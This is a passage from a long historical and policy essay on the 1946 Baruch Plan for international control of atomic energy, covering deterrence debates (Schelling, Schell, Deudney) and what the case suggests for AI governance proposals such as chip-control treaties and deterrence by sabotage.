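| A seized plant gives about a year's warning | Partly held; false if bomb material is ready to use | Weakens it, because other countries might have only weeks to react |

The belief that terror restrains nobody was Baruch's more than the board's, and it has held up worst. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, including those in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and the Falklands, and none of them became nuclear. Schelling (2006) called sixty years without nuclear use a stunning achievement or, failing that, stunning good fortune.

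Baruch's belief that fear does not restrain governments would also have undermined his own plan. He wanted swift and sure punishment, including trials of individuals on the Nuremberg model, and punishment deters through fear. He also kept the board's idea of spreading the plants among countries, which protects those countries only if each host fears what the others would do with their plants. Schelling's quip that "most of what we call civilization depends on reciprocal vulnerability," from Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, applies to the Authority as much as to missiles. If fear does restrain governments, both rival arsenals and plants in other countries are less dangerous than Baruch thought.

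The technical assumptions held up better than the table may suggest. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would have covered both. Finding every source of uranium would have been harder. In the 1980s Iraq extracted it at a fertilizer complex from phosphate rock containing small amounts of uranium. But Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to study how to recover uranium from poor sources, so it might have learned to watch such places.

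Denaturing was a more serious mistake. The natural isotope for denaturing plutonium is plutonium-240, which tends to start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Good designers can work around this, and in 1977 the US government disclosed a 1962 test of a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. Under the board's plan, the Authority would have leased denatured plutonium to national laboratories and power companies. It could have switched them to uranium after discovering the mistake, but it would have had to recall the plutonium from governments that might not want to return it.

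The board also wanted the Authority to do all research on atomic explosives, so an international laboratory would probably have developed the hydrogen bomb. The laboratory's staff would have come from many countries, each of which would have had citizens who knew how to build one. This would have prevented any country from surprising the others with a secret breakthrough, but it would also have shortened the time each country needed to make hydrogen bombs if the system collapsed.

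### A seizure, month by month

Suppose again that country A seizes the Authority's plants on its soil and country B later takes over its own. Each has three reactor complexes. If A has prepared in secret, as Baruch feared, its lead is longer than B's delay alone:

head start = B's delay + the months A saved by preparing in secret

The table assumes that B needs the full twelve months of Baruch's estimate and that each country makes two bombs a month after its first, which is an invented rate.

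| B's delay | Months A saved | A's head start | A's bombs when B finishes its first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 1 month | 3 |
| 1 month | 6 | 7 months | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 months | 25 |

Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb. Having three would be little better if country A meant to use them on cities. Harmon's committee concluded in 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and a large country that had lost three could still finish its own bombs and retaliate. On this reasoning, a short head start would gain A very little.

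But A could aim at B's plants instead. Three bombs might destroy all three, and B would never finish its first bomb. A could then keep building and dictate terms, so a one-month head start might decide the contest. A would not have to wait for its bombs if ordinary aircraft could destroy the plants on the day of the seizure. Schelling saw this possibility in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough, and that nuclear plants would be like the king in chess, the one piece both sides had to protect.

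Precautions that help a system of latent deterrence survive an attack tend to make it harder to inspect. B could protect itself by having more plants. If A has an 80 percent chance of destroying each plant, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all three is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. With twenty plants it falls to about 1 percent. But the Authority would then have twenty dangerous sites to run and audit in B alone, and as many in A. The Authority could instead bury a few plants deep underground, which would protect them from bombs but also make it easier for the host to hide what went on there after expelling the Authority's staff.

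The board's other precaution, keeping stocks small and mostly denatured, has a similar drawback, because B would have little to rebuild with once its plants were gone. The worry over Iran's enriched uranium, which probably survived the attacks on its enrichment plants, shows how much a stock can matter.

### When one side has the bigger army

A country with a much stronger army could also capture plants outside its borders. American planners in the late 1940s expected the Soviet army to advance quickly into Western Europe. Even if the Authority had divided its capacity equally among the Soviet Union, Western Europe and North America, an invasion might have given the Soviet Union two-thirds of it within weeks.

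The stronger army also changes who has a reason to break the treaty. In this example, the Soviet Union could win a war in Europe without atomic bombs, so it might prefer that everyone keep the rules. The United States, watching its allies lose, would be tempted to take back Hanford and Oak Ridge. As the board intended, this violation would be an unmistakable signal, but it would come from the side that had not started the war.

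Schelling asked whether any government would lose a major war without resorting to nuclear weapons. He pointed out that no country had them in 1939, yet one invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended.

Distance would have given the United States some protection. Isegoria quotes Schelling as writing that the country was nearly disarmed by 1944 standards when the Second World War broke out, and that this delayed its part in the fighting but did not prevent it. A country behind an ocean could spend a year making bombs, but France would not have had that time. The Authority might therefore have left the United States fairly safe and its allies exposed, unless they kept much larger conventional forces than they did. American bombs were partly a substitute for those forces, so giving them up would have meant more soldiers and higher taxes, or a weaker promise to defend Europe.

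### Schelling on the race to rearm

Schelling first made the general argument in a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. Governments would still know how to make bombs after dismantling them, so even a disarmed world would need something to deter each country from rebuilding first.

Schelling thought it was more useful to ask how many bombs a country could have, and how soon, than simply whether it has the bomb. Switzerland does not really have an army, he wrote, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs. In 2009 Schelling guessed that if India gave up its bombs, it might need a few weeks or less to build more, since it had made them before.

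The danger comes from differences between these schedules. If two rivals expect to have a few dozen megatons at about the same time, neither has much reason to start the race. If one expects to finish first, it may think it can dominate the other, and the slower country may try to wreck its rival's program before that happens. Schelling wrote that the winner might bomb the other side's nuclear plants, demand that it let in inspectors to dismantle them, or attack its leadership while demanding surrender. The winner could call each of these self-defense.

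Schelling concluded that a world without nuclear weapons would have plans to rebuild them at very short notice and lists of foreign nuclear plants to attack. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, and it would be a nervous world. He suggested that rivals already in a race to rearm could escape it by agreeing to rearm together, building small deterrent forces under the inspectors already in place. It is hard to imagine governments arranging that in a crisis unless they had planned it beforehand.

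Schelling was mainly thinking of countries that had given up existing arsenals. He wrote that a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that a responsible government would make sure it had some. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written when nearly 50,000 nuclear weapons existed, makes a similar objection to total disarmament, because anyone who kept a few weapons would gain an extraordinary advantage.

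That objection is weaker against the 1946 plan, because only the United States had bomb material then, and only a small amount. The Soviet Union would have had to worry about hidden American bombs, but no other country would have had stocks to hide. The Authority would therefore have started in a safer position than a world that disarmed in 1984 or 2009. But it would have lost that advantage, because its own plants would have given every host country trained workers, working reactors and a shorter route to the bomb.

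### Schell's case for deterrence without weapons

Jonathan Schell, a writer at *The New Yorker*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts in *The Abolition* (1984). A letter to The New York Review of Books summarized his argument that nuclear weapons can deter without existing, because the knowledge of how to make them remains. A government considering cheating would know that its rivals could rebuild and retaliate. Schell proposed that the abolition agreement define how ready each country could be to rearm, so that none would have to keep that capacity secret. He would also have allowed defenses against a small hidden force. *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, a critical review in The New Republic, gives the order of his plan as a freeze on arsenals, then abolition, then the defenses.

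Some readers thought this was hardly a change. In *The Abolition*, a review for a Canadian peace paper, McFarlane (1984) complained that the plan continued deterrence. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Schell gave no answers and only wanted the superpowers to "agree to agree." McFarlane described the plan accurately, but its reliance on deterrence is a strength if deterrence works. Zuckerman had a point about how to reach an agreement, but he did not address whether one could last.

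Schell's best argument is that governments would have more time to check an alarm if nobody had an assembled bomb. In 1983 Soviet officers had only minutes to decide whether an attack reported by their warning system was real. Without assembled bombs, the worst false alarm would be a report that a rival had started to build one, and governments would have days or weeks to check it. A frightened submarine captain also could not start a nuclear war, because he would have no nuclear torpedo to fire.

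More time does not always correct a mistake, however. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had banned weapons programs. They were wrong, even though they had months to check and inspectors were in the country. In a disarmed world, the main alarms would be suspicions like this one.

Longer rebuilding times give everyone more time to respond, but Schelling's argument helps to explain why they also give a successful cheat a longer monopoly. Suppose two countries each need four weeks to build a bomb, but neither can judge the other's progress to better than 25 percent. One might be a week ahead without its rival knowing. If each needs a year, the possible lead is three months.

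Whether the urge to strike first would dominate is a matter of judgment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied to Schelling that countries in a disarmed world would be much less likely than he supposed to rebuild their arsenals in a crisis, and less afraid that their rivals would. It also doubted that nuclear weapons had kept the peace between the superpowers. Existing cases support both views. Japan has had enough plutonium for hundreds of bombs for many years and nobody has attacked its plants, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither case is much like a rivalry between disarmed equals, because Japan has an American security guarantee and Israel had its own nuclear weapons when it attacked two countries that had none.

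Schell later accepted some of the difficulties in *The Power of Abolition*. He wrote that if Russia broke an abolition agreement, the United States could do nothing to stop it except rearm, and he agreed that governments would have to address the balance of conventional forces. But he thought critics listed the dangers of abolition without comparing them with the dangers of keeping the weapons. He also thought that great powers that had staked their security on abolition would act together against a smaller country that cheated. This is plausible, but against a great power that cheated, he fell back on latent deterrence, as the board had in 1946.

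### Who would control the Authority?

The board largely left it to the people who would write the charter to decide how the Authority would be governed. Barnard and colleagues suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee it much as Congress and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American agencies. If the permanent members kept their vetoes, any of them might have blocked a budget, the site of a new reactor or a change to the list of dangerous activities, and the Authority could easily have stopped working. Without vetoes, the United States and its friends could usually have outvoted the Soviet Union, and the Soviet side could reasonably have regarded the Authority as belonging to its rivals.

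International recruitment would not have solved this. In the early years, nearly everyone with experience of running plutonium plants was American, British or Canadian. As other countries trained their own experts, their governments would have had strong reasons to place agents in the Authority's laboratories. Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union even at Los Alamos, where security was supposed to be strict. An international bomb laboratory with staff from rival countries could hardly have kept many secrets from those countries' governments.

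The Authority would also have had some economic power as a supplier of electricity and fuel. A hostile majority could have delayed a reactor or withheld fuel to punish a government for something unrelated. The United States used this kind of leverage after 1978, when it held up fuel for India's Tarapur reactors to press India to accept wider inspection. But atomic energy has never provided most of the world's electricity, and few countries would have depended on the Authority as heavily as people in 1946 might have feared.

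The board warned that too much centralization might "make the price of security seem too high." Its Authority would have had no arsenal and only a token guard, so it could not have ruled anyone by force. A director who wanted to build bombs would have needed the help of the country where the plant stood.

Giving the Authority an army would have changed this. According to the extracts in Isegoria, a force stronger than any combination of national forces is a world government, and Schelling thought calling it disarmament was like calling the US Constitution a treaty on currency and commerce. Such a force would have had the most trouble with the most important case, a major country that began to rearm, because few people would have believed its threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that had not yet attacked anyone. Schelling added that if the force became powerful and despotic enough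 to settle every dispute, some people would have to start plotting civil war. Baruch's demand for sure punishment would have pushed the Authority towards this problem, though he never said who would carry it out.

### Oppenheimer and Deudney

Oppenheimer (1948), the main author of the board's report, looked back on the plan in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, when the UN talks had nearly failed. He opened with a story about Confucius, who meets a woman who has lost one relative after another to a tiger. When he asks why she does not move away, she says that the government there is so excellent. Oppenheimer said that American atomic policy often reminded him of this story. The proposals could be excellent and still not remove the danger.

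Oppenheimer did not think that clever rules alone could have made the Authority safe. Its staff would have had to work together across borders for years, in a world much more open than the Soviet government was willing to accept. In a lecture later that year, republished by Reader Supported News as *The Open Mind*, he said that the main aim of American atomic policy had been "totally frustrated" and that this failure would force the country to act partly against its original purposes. If he was right about openness, it would also have eased some of Schelling's fears, because countries that know what their rivals are doing are less likely to imagine a secret race. But the Authority would then have needed much of the trust it was supposed to create.

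In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney relies more on structure. He argues that people are in danger both when nobody restrains their armed neighbors and when one ruler holds all the arms. He thinks nuclear weapons have made the world so small that anarchy among states is intolerable, but that a world state with a monopoly on them could become a tyranny nobody could overthrow. He prefers arrangements in which governments bind one another and no center can dominate. His main historical model is the American union before the Civil War, in which the states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army.

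By this standard the board's plan looks better than Baruch's. It spread the plants around, gave the Authority little force and left other countries able to respond to a seizure. But Deudney's example also shows the danger of lightly guarded sites. When Southern states left the union in the winter of 1860–61, they seized many of the federal forts and arsenals on their territory. The small garrisons could seldom resist, and the fighting began at one of the few forts that had held out.

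### What the comparison can settle

Any estimate of how safe the Authority would have been depends on how it came into being. Stalin refused it, so a history in which it operated has to start with a different Soviet government, or at least much better relations between the great powers. Such a world would probably have been safer with almost any system, so if it had gone eighty years without an atomic war, the Authority might deserve only a small part of the credit. *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament* (Miles, 2018) similarly argues that governments cannot safely separate getting rid of nuclear weapons from getting rid of the reasons for having them.

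It is fairer to imagine the Authority among the same suspicious governments that built the real arsenals. It would have had to survive the crises over Berlin and Korea with its plants exposed, a large Soviet army in Europe, and either a veto or a Western majority in its governing body. It seems more likely than not that at least one great power would have tried to break out within a few decades, though this is a political judgment that no calculation can confirm. The Authority would probably have given leaders a stronger reason to strike first in a crisis than the submarines and silos of the late 1960s did. The difference from the 1950s is smaller, because bombers crowded on a few airfields also gave leaders a strong reason to strike first.

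A breakdown would have been less destructive, at least at first, because a country that had just won a race to rearm might have had a few dozen bombs instead of thousands. How much this matters depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that deterrence carries a 0.5 percent annual risk of a war that kills 200 million people, and the Authority a 2 percent annual risk of one that kills 30 million. The average toll is

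0.005 × 200 million = 1 million deaths a year under deterrence

0.02 × 30 million = 0.6 million deaths a year under the Authority

The Authority would be the better choice in this example, even though war is four times as likely under it as under deterrence. If a war under the Authority killed 60 million people because both sides kept building bombs after the fighting started, its expected toll would rise to 1.2 million deaths a year, and deterrence would be better. The Second World War killed about 60 million people, nearly all of them with conventional weapons.

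## What the case is taken to show about deciding early, and its use for AI

People often cite 1946 when they argue about how governments should handle a dangerous new technology, in recent years usually AI. Some conclude that governments should seek central control before rivals catch up. Others conclude that governments should not centralize out of early fear, or that partial controls can still come after a first attempt fails. Skeptics reply that nobody in 1946 had a real choice, so we can learn little from the case about choosing.

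### Act before rivals catch up

On this view, central control was possible for a few years at most, and every advance in the Soviet program made it less likely. A government that sees a comparable technology coming should therefore seek an agreement while few countries have that technology. This follows only if agreement gets harder as rivals advance, if it was within reach at the start, and if people knew enough then to design a system that worked.

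After 1946, abolishing the bomb got harder but limiting arsenals got easier. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, so inspectors who could account for 99 percent of the material would have missed less than a tenth of a bomb. Once the world had nearly 50,000 warheads, the same 1 percent error could have hidden about 500. But in 1946 the Soviet Union had little to trade and much to fear from inspectors. By 1972 it had its own silos and submarines, which could be counted by satellite, and it signed agreements on both missiles and missile defenses.

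Agreement was almost certainly impossible in 1946, because Stalin had already committed himself to a bomb. Approaching the Soviet Union in 1944, as Bohr wanted, might have gone better, but no government tried it. The board of consultants knew enough to design a coherent system of international control in seven weeks, but the design relied too much on denaturing, and the board could not have known that submarines would one day make retaliation secure.

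So the case supports the narrower lesson that a dangerous material is easiest to control before anyone has large stocks of it. It gives little reason to expect rivals to agree early.

*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, makes the stronger claim that the Baruch Plan was the alternative to decades of close calls, including one in 1995, when Russian leaders briefly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an attack. This argument compares real incidents with a plan that was never carried out. An Authority with plants in rival countries would have had false alarms too, probably about secret preparations to seize the plants.

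### Do not centralize out of early fear

Many intelligent people in 1945 expected rival arsenals to end in atomic war. No such war has happened in the eighty years since, and governments would have given up a good deal of independence to a world authority meant to prevent it. The opposite lesson is therefore to distrust early fears and let several powers hold a new technology.

Eighty years without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was small. The record also comes from a world with only a few nuclear powers, and the two largest spent decades stopping other countries from joining them. Nobody knows what would have happened with the 25 nuclear powers that Kennedy feared. Anyone who cites the record as evidence against central control therefore has to count the nonproliferation regime as part of what worked.

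Pluralism also became safer because engineers found ways to hide and harden nuclear forces. The first missile submarine went on patrol 14 years after Baruch's speech. A government that trusted pluralism in 1946 would have been betting that engineers would find such protections, and there may be no comparable ones for a different technology.

The claim that countries with nuclear weapons must soon fight has proved false. Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war largely because he believed it. If the United States had followed his advice, it might have started a war out of fear of one that has still not happened. Early fear is a poor reason to take drastic and irreversible steps, but a proposal that the other side is free to refuse is not such a step.

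### Partial controls can come later

The International Atomic Energy Agency began work 11 years after Baruch spoke, the NPT opened for signature after 22 years, and the superpowers limited missile defenses after 26. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay written with AI in mind, suggests that a partial, targeted agency may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. ControlAI draws a similar lesson from the arms talks that led to the 1972 agreements, where bitter rivals learned to check on each other without sending inspectors.

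These controls were useful, but waiting for them was dangerous. American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the time the NPT opened for signature. The delay was tolerable only because none of those weapons was used in a war.

Partial controls also fail in some cases. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea left it. Four failures among nearly 200 countries is a good record if the world can survive a few more nuclear states, but it would be a terrible one for a technology that could destroy everyone if a single country misused it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but argues that even one superintelligence built by a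 country outside a treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, governments cannot count on another chance to control AI after a first failure.

### Nobody had a real choice

A skeptic can object that this assumes someone in 1946 could have chosen differently. On this view, Stalin would not give up his bomb and Truman would not be the first to give up his, so rival arsenals were coming whatever Baruch proposed. The skeptic is probably right about the Authority, since the talks failed for several reasons at once.

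Smaller choices remained, however. Truman could have named conditions for giving up American bombs, and he could have asked the Soviet Union for a ban on thermonuclear tests before November 1952. Canada and the United States could have insisted on inspection before they helped India with a reactor. None of these would have produced an Authority, but some might have slowed the arms race or the spread of the bomb.

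Anyone planning a similar treaty can also learn from a failure with many causes. A better negotiator or a cleverer voting rule will not be enough if the parties still fear inspection and neither will go first. But the skeptic is right that the outcome does not show which system was better, since no government compared central control with deterrence and found deterrence safer.

### What one case can support

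Zaidi and Dafoe describe the period as close to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. A simple calculation shows how little one success proves. Suppose that every dangerous technology in the hands of rival powers has the same unknown chance, q, of causing no catastrophe, and that at the start every value of q seems equally likely. After one success, the chance that q is below some value x is

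x²

There is still a 25 percent chance that q is below one-half. The middle 90 percent of the possibilities runs from about 0.22 to 0.97, so the system could usually fail or almost never fail. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the bomb and later technologies are similar enough to share one value of q. It also ignores survivorship bias, since people can count successes only if they survived.

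A single case can still disprove a claim that something must happen or can never happen. This one shows that rival nuclear powers do not always go to war within a few decades, and that most governments will put up with foreign inspectors at their nuclear plants.

The case also contains many smaller observations of how officials formed beliefs and responded to information under pressure. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying these instead of reasoning mainly from the outcome. For example, half a dozen informed people or groups forecast how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, and their estimates ranged from three years to twenty or more. This is decent evidence that experts may disagree widely about how long a lead will last, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

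### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's working paper of March 2021 was the first detailed study of the 1946 negotiations written with AI in mind. Its most hopeful lesson is that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy, which is more likely if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and there is already a sense of crisis in world politics. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support may be shallow. Some officials who backed international control would accept it only if the United States gave up nothing important.

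They also expect policy to be muddled, especially where secrets are involved. In August 1945 the US government published a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves, who was usually strict about secrecy, supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and mark the limit of what anyone could reveal. The Soviet secret police had the book translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves cut a reference to an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, and the Soviets noticed when they compared the two editions.

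Scientists helped to make international control respectable, but they spent much of 1946 on the domestic fight over whether civilians or soldiers would run atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe think this left the scientists less time to examine the plan for international control. They add that violent solutions can also gain respectable supporters. Several American generals and well-known journalists favored preventive war in the late 1940s.

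The paper also describes how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programs. AI is already useful throughout the economy, and its development is harder to monitor from outside. Its dangers are also less obvious. Governments in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, while a future technology may do no visible harm until it is too late to control. Some of these contrasts have weakened since 2021. For example, Zaidi and Dafoe called AI more public than nuclear technology, but in 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training methods.

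The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is when a country can safely stop building more. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a secure second strike because, as McNamara's staff found, extra warheads add little damage. A country that has enough can let its rival build more, which made it possible for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau for AI. A better system might improve a country's weapons, economy and research, including its AI research, so a government that stopped might fall further behind every year.

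This difference undercuts the argument that AI can safely be left to rival powers because nuclear weapons were. It also makes later partial controls less likely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad AI agreement will come until the great powers have a similar shared idea of stability. The dates roughly fit, since the Soviet Union was building its first large protected forces when the NPT opened for signature. But the superpowers had already cooperated in the IAEA for a decade, so some controls came before mutual vulnerability was secure.

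However, the claim that AI's value won't level off is a conjecture. Hardly anyone in 1946 foresaw that the value of nuclear weapons would level off, and some strategists doubt that it ever fully did. Nuclear weapons might also limit the value of AI. A country with missile submarines could still threaten a rival that had far better AI, unless the AI helped the rival find the submarines.

### A treaty that controls chips

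The most detailed proposal in the tradition of 1946 is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and argues that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction.

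Developers train AI models on specialized chips, and the agreement would limit the number of calculations in a training run.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² calculations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Prohibited |
| Owning computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a monitored facility |
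| Research that would make training much more efficient or undermine verification | Restricted or prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the limit is below what companies had already used in training. People could keep using existing models.

The rule about chips resembles the board's rule about uranium mines. An unregistered cluster would be a violation even if its owner used it for weather forecasting, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. Governments and companies would still own their chips, subject to inspection, as they own their reactors under the NPT, whereas the Authority would have owned the plants itself. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, cites nuclear precedents for many of the proposal's articles, from Article I of the NPT to the secrecy rules in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

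Chips are in some ways a better point of control than uranium.

| | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Deposits in many countries | Mostly Nvidia designs, made by one Taiwanese company on one Dutch company's machines |
| Finding hidden stocks | Hard, though radiation can help | Hard, with no radiation to detect |
| Amount needed | Several kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, falling slowly with better designs | Falls about threefold a year for a given ability |
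| Copying the product | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it |
| Ordinary uses | Mainly power stations | Much of the economy |

The chip supply chain is more like the enrichment plants of 1946 than like uranium ore, because few organizations can build chip factories. But centrifuges later made enrichment plants much smaller and easier to hide, so the comparison is less reassuring than it first seems.

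The more serious problem is that the computing needed to train an equally capable model keeps falling, which would shorten the warning time even if nobody bought another chip. Suppose 16 hidden chips each do 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. They would need about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ calculations. After two years of improvement at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run one-ninth as large would produce an equally capable model, and the same chips could finish it in a little over five months.

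Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose monitoring these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. In 1946 the board listed this kind of checking on people among the reasons inspection would fail. Nuclear inspectors have since done better than the board expected, but mostly by measuring material, so their record is weak evidence on whether anyone can police research.

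The proposal's political design draws more on the lessons of 1946. It would start with small steps that the United States and China take together, such as tracking their own chips and announcing large training runs in advance, so neither would have to reveal everything before the other did. A council of the two countries would decide by consensus, which gives each a veto. But according to MIRI, members could still use sanctions, and in extreme cases cyberattacks or military force, against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Baruch's critics made a similar argument, that a veto could not stop governments from responding to a serious violation. A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the NPT, and cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

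The nuclear record also supports the case for acting soon. Chips are spreading, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control its use as well as its training. Large nuclear stocks posed a similar problem, but this one is worse because copying a model takes no new material. The United States and China are also closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

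The agreement's weak point is that the United States and China would have to consent to it. The superpowers cooperated on the NPT because it restrained other countries and left their own arsenals alone. This agreement would require both countries to restrain themselves, as the Baruch Plan would have required of the superpowers, and to enforce the rules on everyone else, as partly happened under the NPT. When the paper was published at a conference in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will did not exist. They also admit that leaving chips in place might let a country that broke the agreement build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but would give up many present uses of AI.

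### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024. It brings together ten nongovernmental organizations and wants a treaty led by the United States and China. He lists prominent people who have spoken favorably of the Baruch Plan as a model, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, but none of them belongs to the Coalition.

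The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI aims to persuade about a dozen people who might influence President Trump. In its appeals, it points out that Baruch gave his speech on June 14, 1946, the day Trump was born. In the autumn of 2026, the Coalition reported spending about $7,500 a month. It had held a roundtable in Washington in September and then turned the program into private consultations.

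The Coalition argues that a pragmatic president can make a radical offer when the moment is right, as Truman did in 1946. It blames the Baruch Plan's failure partly on the way governments negotiated. Guerreschi, in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, recommends an assembly of governments in which no state would have a veto, modeled on the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* adds that powerful states should have more weight in the assembly.

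This misreads the main obstacle, which was the Soviet Union's objection to foreign ownership and inspectors. A different voting rule would not have changed that. The convention of 1787 is a poor guide too. Rhode Island refused to attend and joined the new union only in 1790, after the Senate voted to cut off its trade. Twelve states could pressure a very small one this way, but no assembly could do the same to the United States or China. Guerreschi seems to accept this when he writes that even a treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter without those two. Each would have a veto in practice, whatever the assembly's rules.

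### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from deterrence instead. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Spies might tamper with the training, hackers might attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort a government might fire missiles at the data center. They expect this threat to deter any country from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

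Nuclear deterrence worked best when each side could protect the forces it would use to retaliate, whereas MAIM requires that neither side can protect its most important AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as proof that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, and they want similar understandings against fortifying data centers. The treaty lasted thirty years, but it preserved each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds.

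Timing is essential for a country that relies on sabotage, because it has to notice the right project and know how close it is to completion. A country that relies on retaliation can wait until its rival acts. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years. A large data center is easier to see than a secret reactor, but it is hard to tell from outside what its owners are training.

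The closest nuclear precedents for MAIM are attacks on nuclear programs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's enrichment plant. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and ten years later inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret program. After the attacks on Iran in 2025, inspectors lost sight of its enriched uranium. In each case a stronger country attacked a weaker one. Neither superpower bombed the other's nuclear plants during the Cold War, so there is no example of such attacks keeping two equals at peace. Iran's case also suggests that a country that fears sabotage will hide its work, although Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to be more transparent.

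*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends better security, so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot steal AI models. But protecting a company's models from theft also leaves rival governments fewer covert ways to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

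The paper's other use of the nuclear precedent is sounder. It proposes that the great powers keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they restricted fissile material, and the superpowers did cooperate on those restrictions even while they were rivals. The paper's case against central control is weaker. It argues that a moratorium would fail without verification, but says only that an international consortium like the one Baruch proposed has attracted less interest from policymakers. That is a reason to doubt that a consortium will be created, but it doesn't show that one would be unsafe.

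### Objections to the comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. One of her examples is a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States launch a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. She also notes that only the president can order a US nuclear strike, whereas the head of an AI company can release a model to the public that other people may later misuse to cause harm. She grants that the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

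Her point about companies is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the 1946 plan. The American government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could have handed them over. A government that signed an AI treaty would first have to gain similar control over private companies at home. But her objection to the Manhattan Project comparison does not count against studying the talks that followed the project, which were meant to prevent a race.

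*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's security center, warns that comparing AI with a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race. The warning has merit, because a government that believes the first country to reach superintelligence will win everything has a strong reason to race or to attack. In the late 1940s, some people proposed a preventive war because they believed that war was inevitable once two sides had nuclear weapons.

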